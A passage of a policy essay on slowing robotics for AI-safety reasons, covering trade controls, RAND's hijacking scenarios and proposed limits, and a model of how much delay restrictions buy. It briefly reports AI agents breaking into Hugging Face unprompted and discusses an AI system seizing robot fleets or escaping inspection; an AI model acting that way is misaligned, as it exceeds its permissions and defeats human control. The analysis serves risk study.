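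In October 2025 China also announced rules covering magnets that foreign companies make with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. They resembled the American rule on foreign goods made with American technology. China suspended the new rules in November, before the part on foreign-made magnets took effect.

China can use its control over magnets mainly to limit how many robots the United States builds, while the United States can use its control over Nvidia's robot computers mainly to limit how capable China's robots are. Neither government can do much to delay or worsen the other's robots without inviting a response. American humanoid makers are in the most awkward position, because the FCC's rule requires them to use mostly American parts while their motors still depend on Chinese magnets. The magnets are probably cheap enough to fit within the rule's 35 percent allowance for foreign parts,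 but the companies can't finish their robots if the magnets don't arrive.

### RAND's limits on what robots can do

Michael Vermeer, who worked on RAND's extinction study, also co-wrote *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), which warns that a single software update could one day put millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones, under hostile control. An attacker wouldn't need to build any robots, because they could take over ones that people had already bought and connected to the internet.

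Their worst case requires a flaw that many robots share and an attacker able to exploit it, who could be a hostile state or an AI system acting for itself. In one scenario, hijacked robots and vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads that ambulances and fire engines need. About a million people live or work in the area. Rebuilding would take longer if robots had already replaced the people who repaired such places.

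Parts of this are already plausible. The intruder who reached thousands of home robots showed that one flaw can expose a whole fleet, and the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. But a hijacked robot vacuum gives an attacker a camera and little physical strength. Few humanoids are in use, so nearly all of the millions of robots in this argument are cars, drones and machines without hands. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable AI model, and these hardly exist yet.

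They offer a long menu of possible limits, and say that each would need careful thought before anyone adopted it:

- Keep AI with general human-level ability out of the systems that control robots, and use narrower AI there instead. General AI also couldn't write or install a robot's controller unless a person authorised and supervised it.
- Block wireless signals except from authorised sources, and deliver software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations.
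- Limit speed, range of movement and turning force. A robot that looks after elderly people could have a weak grip, for example.
- Give robots an encrypted link that lets people take over, receivers that make them keep away from dangerous sites, and a safe way to shut down.

Some of these restrictions would help more than others. Updating robots by cable would stop attackers from reaching them wirelessly while they work, but if somebody corrupted the manufacturer's update, each robot would still receive it the next time it charged. A limit on force would have to be built into the hardware, as with the threshold for hands. Vermeer and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they suggest leaving out joints, hands and computing power that a robot doesn't need for its job.

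The first limit would interfere with research like the ENPIRE experiments, in which AI agents ran the robots by themselves. Somebody would have to decide how closely a person must supervise an agent and how general an AI system must be before the limit applies.

Vermeer and colleagues also propose that restrictions depend on where a robot works. They would allow a robot that only vacuums floors in most homes and offices, but not in the Oval Office. A more capable robot would need more safeguards, and its maker would have to justify each extra ability. They would ban a few things outright, such as armed, generally capable robots in civilian hands.

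### Why RAND rejects broad bans

They write that "broad bans on robots are not likely to be desirable or feasible", except for the most dangerous combinations. Bans are undesirable because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and they expect the benefits to exceed the risks in most settings. A ban also needs agreement that it's necessary, and people who would profit from robots have little reason to agree.

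Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Some makers would deliberately break the rules, while others would follow the wording but defeat the purpose, as a maker of robotic hands could by removing one motor to stay under a limit. Inspectors would also struggle to check a very large number of robots. Vermeer and colleagues draw partly on the debate about banning autonomous weapons and offer no new evidence about robots, but the same problems arise in any attempt to write a threshold for hands.

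Their case against broad bans is weaker when the danger comes from the total number of robots. Suppose officials review a million robots one at a time and correctly approve each one because the good it does in its warehouse or hospital justifies a small risk of hijacking. An attacker could still use the million robots together. Reviewing each context separately doesn't account for this shared risk unless someone also limits the total or makes sure the robots don't all have the same flaws.

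The argument also depends on security working. Good encryption and careful updates may be enough against criminals, and perhaps against most states, but they offer less protection against an AI system that is better at finding flaws than the people who designed the defences. Someone who expects such a system would reasonably give more weight to hardware limits, even expensive ones. Vermeer and colleagues partly agree, since they call restricting certain capabilities the most effective strategy and object mainly to its cost.

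### Slower, faster or somewhere else

The table sorts the measures by their main aim. The effects it lists are judgements, because most of the measures are too new or too hypothetical for anyone to have measured what they do.

| Measure | Main aim | Likely effect on robotics |
|---|---|---|
| FCC listing | Preventing espionage and sabotage, and protecting American makers | Moves production to the United States; slows some American firms at first and may speed them up later |
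| GUARD Act and American Security Robotics Act | Preventing espionage and protecting the military | Moves some government orders to other makers |
| Possible American tariffs | Market protection | Moves production and raises the cost of building robots |
| Proposed American export controls | Military and economic advantage | Slows the best Chinese robots for a while and encourages Chinese substitutes |
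| China's magnet controls | Bargaining power and military advantage | Slows makers outside China and encourages new magnet factories |
| RAND's proposed limits | Preventing hijacking, including by AI | Slows the most capable robots and favours specialised ones |

Only RAND's proposals are meant to reduce AI risk directly, and no government appears to have adopted them as a package. The FCC listing overlaps with them a little, because fewer foreign robots would mean fewer machines that a foreign government could hijack through their makers. But an AI system could try to take control of robots regardless of where they were made. If the listing left American buyers with only a few domestic models, a single flaw might let an attacker control a larger share of the country's robots.

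The listing could speed up development or slow it down. *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that it creates a protected market in which American manufacturers can finally compete. Protection gives investors a reason to pay for factories that Chinese competition might otherwise have put out of business. But American laboratories and warehouses can't buy the next generation of cheap Chinese robots, so they may collect less of the data that robots need to learn. Any slowdown will probably come first, since a company can lose access to a robot immediately but takes years to build a factory.

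The US government clearly wants more robots. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes the official finding that the United States increasingly depends on advanced robots for manufacturing and "military dominance", and needs a secure domestic industry to supply them. If two countries each try to build a complete robot industry, they may well end up with more factories, and more people who know how to run them, than if one country had supplied both. That would make a later agreement to limit robots harder to reach, because each government would have more to lose.

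People who want to restrict robots for AI safety could learn from the FCC's method. The agency withheld an approval that companies already needed, so it didn't have to search workshops or judge a robot's skill. The rule took effect a day after the agency received the finding. A future law could use the same approval to cap the number of humanoids or require hardware limits on their hands. It would also have to cover American robots and remove the exemption for the federal government, which may become one of the largest buyers of capable robots.

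## How much delay a restriction could buy

Export controls delayed some centrifuge and rocket programmes by years, but none of them could hand its research to AI systems partway through. A simple model can only illustrate how much difference that could make, because nobody has measured its inputs for robot hands.

### A restriction that ends when AI takes over

Let W be the years of work left, at today's pace, before robots have good enough hands. Let T be the number of years until AI systems take over the research, which then runs faster by a factor of s, the research speed-up from Amdahl's law. Let f be the share of today's pace that continues despite the restriction, because some countries ignore it and some companies evade it. A complete worldwide stop means f = 0.

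Suppose W is larger than T, so people haven't finished the hands when AI takes over. Without a restriction, people do T years' worth of work in the first T years, and AI systems do the remaining W − T at s times the speed. The hands are ready after

T + (W − T)/s

Now suppose the restriction works until T and then fails completely, perhaps because AI systems can do the research where no inspector would notice. By then people have done only fT years' worth of work, so the hands are ready after

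T + (W − fT)/s

Subtracting the first time from the second gives

delay = (1 − f)T/s

If a restriction lasts T years and a fraction f of the work continues, it holds back (1 − f)T years of work. AI systems later do that work s times as fast, so the net delay is (1 − f)T/s years. A complete worldwide stop lasting five years would therefore cause a delay of about 2.3 years if s is 2.2, or about one year if s is 5.3. Both values of s assume that AI makes the thinking ten times faster but doesn't speed up the physical work, which takes up 40 percent of the original project in the first case and 10 percent in the second. If 60 percent of the work continues during the restriction, which seems more realistic, the delay falls to about 0.9 or 0.4 years.

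A ban causes a longer delay if the robot hands are nearly ready. With W = 3, people would finish them at year three, two years before AI takes over the work. A complete stop until year five would move the finish to about year 6.4.

### A restriction that outlasts the takeover

The result changes a lot if the restriction keeps working on AI-run research. After T, the research then runs at fs instead of s, and the hands are ready after T + (W − fT)/(fs). The delay becomes

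delay = (1 − f)W/(fs)

With W = 15, f = 0.6 and s = 2.2, the delay is about 4.6 years, five times as long as when the same restriction ends at T. The table uses W = 15, T = 5 and unrounded values of s throughout.

| Restriction | Delay if s = 2.2 | Delay if s = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all work, ends when AI takes over | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| Lets 60% continue, ends when AI takes over | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
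| Lets 60% continue, starts when AI takes over | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Lets 60% continue, never ends | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Enforcement matters more after AI takes over because no faster period follows in which to catch up. In this example, most of the work also remains at that point, since ten of the 15 years' worth would normally be done after T. A restriction that started at T would buy more than three times as much delay as one that ended at T.

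The delay from a lasting restriction doesn't depend on T, which is important because T may be much shorter than five years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably be good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If T is one year, a complete stop that ends at T gives less than six months of delay, and a restriction that ends at T but lets 60 percent of the work continue gives about two months. The lasting restriction still gives 4.6 years.

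These forecasts deserve some caution. They rely heavily on a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI causing that much speed-up by November. The 1.7 figure is about the closest thing to a measurement of s, but it comes from research done almost entirely on computers.

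W is even less certain. With W = 15, the hands would be ready in 9.6 years without a restriction, which is close to Cotra's estimate that AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median of 50 years would correspond to a W of about 103, and a lasting restriction would then delay the hands by more than 30 years. These conversions are rough because Cotra and Lee were discussing a whole economy without people, not just hands. A restriction adds the most time if robots were coming slowly anyway, which is when people need extra time least. Under Lee's estimate, it would also have to hold for about 80 years, nearly twice as long as CoCom lasted.

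The least realistic assumption is probably that f stays at 0.6. Capable AI would make it easier for more countries and secret laboratories to ignore the restriction. If f rose to 0.9 after the takeover, the delay would fall from 4.6 years to about 1.5. To keep f down, governments would have to control what AI-run research still needs from the physical world, such as parts, test laboratories and factories. They would have to set up the licences and inspections while the industry is still small, even though most of the benefit would come later.

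### Sudden progress and backlogs

The model assumes that research advances steadily, but it tends to come in bursts. If somebody invents a cheap, durable artificial skin next year, several years of expected work could be finished in a few months, and a ban that starts afterwards would be too late to delay it. AI systems also already do parts of the design work, so s will rise gradually rather than jump on a single date, and it will rise differently for software and for tendons.

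A ban can also leave a backlog of ideas and components that companies put to use all at once when it ends. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, describes how this could happen with AI training, as an objection to restricting it. Training runs grow at first partly because companies spend more on them. Once the leading company reaches the most it is willing to spend, runs can grow only as computing gets cheaper and the economy expands. If a pause comes before companies reach that limit, they could catch up afterwards by suddenly spending much more.

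Robotics looks likely to catch up quickly after a ban, because companies have trained their robot models with so little computing power that they could use far more as soon as the ban ended. Meanwhile, carmakers would have kept improving motors, phone makers would have kept improving cameras, and AI developers would have better models ready to control robot hands. If other industries did half of the blocked work anyway, the 2.3-year delay from a complete stop would shrink to a little over one year.

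Some kinds of progress can't build up during a ban, though. Developers can't run a six-month wear test on a robot hand they aren't allowed to make, or collect training data from robots they can't sell. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes a similar point about AI, that progress attracts the revenue, investment and researchers that lead to more progress. An industry without customers for five years would lose some engineers, and they might not come back. The backlog would therefore probably be larger for control software than for hands.

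A backlog could also make the arrival of robots more dangerous. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, discusses Tom Davidson's worry that chips accumulated during a slowdown would act as "dry tinder" if the agreement broke down and a race began. The reviewer replies that the risk depends less on the speed of the race than on how much people know about aligning AI when it starts, and that they will know more after a delay. This reply works for robots only if people use the extra years to learn how to align AI. Otherwise, a more capable AI gets its robots over a shorter period, and people have less time to react.

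The model also leaves out every danger that doesn't involve robots. If a quarter of the risk from AI depends on capable robots, even a perfect, permanent ban on them would remove at most a quarter of the total risk.

### Limiting computing power instead

A limit on AI computing power would postpone T. For each year of delay, people spend a year on robotics research that AI would have done in 1/s years, so the hands arrive 1 − 1/s years later. If T moved from five years to ten, the hands would arrive about 2.7 years later at s = 2.2 and four years later at s = 5.3. Both delays are longer than the one from stopping all robotics research for the first five years. Unlike a robot ban, the limit on computing would also postpone the dangerous AI itself.

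There is some evidence that less computing power means slower AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes about half the time. They derived that the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of training compute, assuming that AI can't keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. If it can, limiting the growth of computing power would slow progress less.

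Whether a pause in AI would slow robotics more directly is debatable. If today's models are intelligent enough for much manual work and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary engineering, robots would probably keep spreading during a pause. A pause might encourage robot makers to commit to a design, since they would no longer gain much by waiting for next year's models. But a pause that limited the supply of GPUs would raise their price for robotics companies too. Robotics is limited more by data than by computing, but companies generate some of that data in simulation, which takes a lot of computing. The direct effect is probably small while robot models remain small, so most of the delay would come from postponing T.

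Even a strict limit on computing may not gain much time by itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log what they use their chips for and let an independent auditor check. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. If T also moved by a year, robot hands would arrive about six months later.

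The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* aims for a much longer delay, with a scenario in which American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* in July 2026 that delay "gives society more time to prepare". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

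No comparable estimate would be possible for robot hands, because a hidden laboratory needs only a few of them. The plan limits robots as well as chips, because it would allow AI about as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and such AI could design robots. According to the LessWrong review, participating countries would let robot production grow no more than fourfold a year and confine AI-run industry to special zones. In 2032 the United States would cap robots at 80 million, and companies would pay around $200,000 for each permit.

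That limit is much looser than a ban on dexterous hands. If the 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 quadrupled every year, annual shipments would pass 80 million in a little over six years. Even so, *Plan A by AI 2040* calls the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, which seems sensible if the alternative is delaying the chip controls.

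### What people would give up

The permit price roughly indicates how much output a restriction would sacrifice. A company would pay $200,000 for a permit only if it expected to earn at least that much from the robot, after paying for the robot. At that price, a cap that kept out another ten million robots could cost up to $2 trillion. A smuggler who avoided the permit would also save several times what a robot body might cost. But the $200,000 price comes from a scenario in which AI has already made the economy grow extremely fast, and ordinary robots in today's economy would be worth less.

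Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". According to the review, *AI 2040* has American output growing by just over 80 percent a year from 2033, despite the restrictions. The reviewer expects 30 to 60 percent a year with weaker restrictions. If growth is anywhere near these rates, people could give up a lot of it and still become much richer. If AI turns out to be less productive, the gain would be smaller and a ban on robots would take away a larger share of it.

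A delay would harm some people who need robots soon. An 85-year-old who needs help getting out of bed may never benefit from a robot that arrives 4.6 years late. A government could exempt care robots, but a robot needs very good hands to dress someone safely. Its maker could use the same design elsewhere, so each exemption of this kind raises f.

Dangerous work is easier to accommodate. A rule that allowed remote control would keep many of the safety benefits, because people could operate robots in mines or on power lines from a safe distance. It would also keep people employed, but every session could produce training data for robots that need no operator.

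Suppose the robots would prevent 20,000 deaths at work each year. Delaying them by 4.6 years would then result in 92,000 more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in 87,000, counting only the eight billion people alive today. That reduction is so small that someone could use the same arithmetic to justify delaying almost any technology. It is harder to know whether the delay would reduce the risk at all, since a backlog or a less careful country's lead in robots could increase it.

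Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent, and describes holding back technology as historically one of the worst possible bets. The essay supports the plan on the grounds that the slower path would still bring enormous benefits. That defence is weaker for a ban on robots, which would directly block some of those benefits.

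### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, makes the best-known general case for considering a slowdown in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complains that people who worry about extinction will attempt extremely ambitious technical projects but dismiss slowing down as too hard. She tentatively thinks slowing down is a good idea, though she isn't sure about any particular slowdown. Her main point is that people should think about it properly.

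She argues that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed that mould affected bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

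She thinks even a year or two of delay could be valuable. Each year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go into something useful. Relations between countries and public opinion can also change quickly, so people who gain one year may get a chance to gain more. She warns against treating a law as worthless because it won't stop every dangerous project. A restriction on robots with f = 0.6 illustrates her point, since it lets most of the work continue but could still add several years of delay if it lasted.

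Grace also considers the objection that regulators don't understand advanced AI. She answers that they needn't understand something to slow it down, because badly designed rules slow industries every day. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is only to slow robotics within one country, but the FCC's robot rule could leave the world with more robot factories. She takes more seriously the objection that people who can slow AI only by a limited amount should save that effort until the technology is close to being dangerous. The model supports this for robots, provided that governments already have the means to enforce a restriction.

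The objection that matters most for robots is that careful countries would fall behind careless ones. Grace uses a simple game to argue that this isn't always a reason to race. Two players each decide whether to build dangerous AI, which costs one unit. If either builds it, there is a chance q that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. If there's no catastrophe, a player who built it alone takes ten units from the other. A player who builds alone can therefore expect

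−1 − 10q + 10(1 − q) = 9 − 20q

If neither player builds, both get zero, so a player gains by building alone only if q is below 0.45. Against an opponent who builds, a player gets −1 − 10q by building and −10 by holding back, so building is better if q is below 0.9. Grace works through q = 0.5, where each player does best by copying the other. Two governments that trusted each other could then both stop, and neither would have a reason to cheat.

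Robot hands probably belong at the low end of this range, because one country's decision to build them is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. If q is 0.05, each country does better by building them regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. A shared understanding of the danger wouldn't be enough to stop them. They would need an agreement with inspections and penalties, unless q looked much higher.

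The United States may lose less by slowing AI itself than people fear. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the current gap, if they couldn't follow American methods and models. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to learn from, and its progress would slow too.

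This reasoning doesn't apply to robots, because China already leads in making them. Its share of the world's new industrial robots rose from about a fifth to more than half in ten years, according to an International Federation of Robotics statement on I-Connect007. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports that the Communist Party has named humanoids one of six new drivers of economic growth. Beijing seems unlikely to want fewer robots, though it might welcome fewer robot companies because it worries about too much investment in the industry.

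At least two-thirds of the humanoids shipped in 2025 came from China. If shipments are a fair guide to research, f might be at least two-thirds under a ban that China did not join. With T = 5 and s = 2.2, a ban that ended when AI took over would then delay robot hands by at most about nine months. The countries that adopted it would also have to buy those hands from China or go without.
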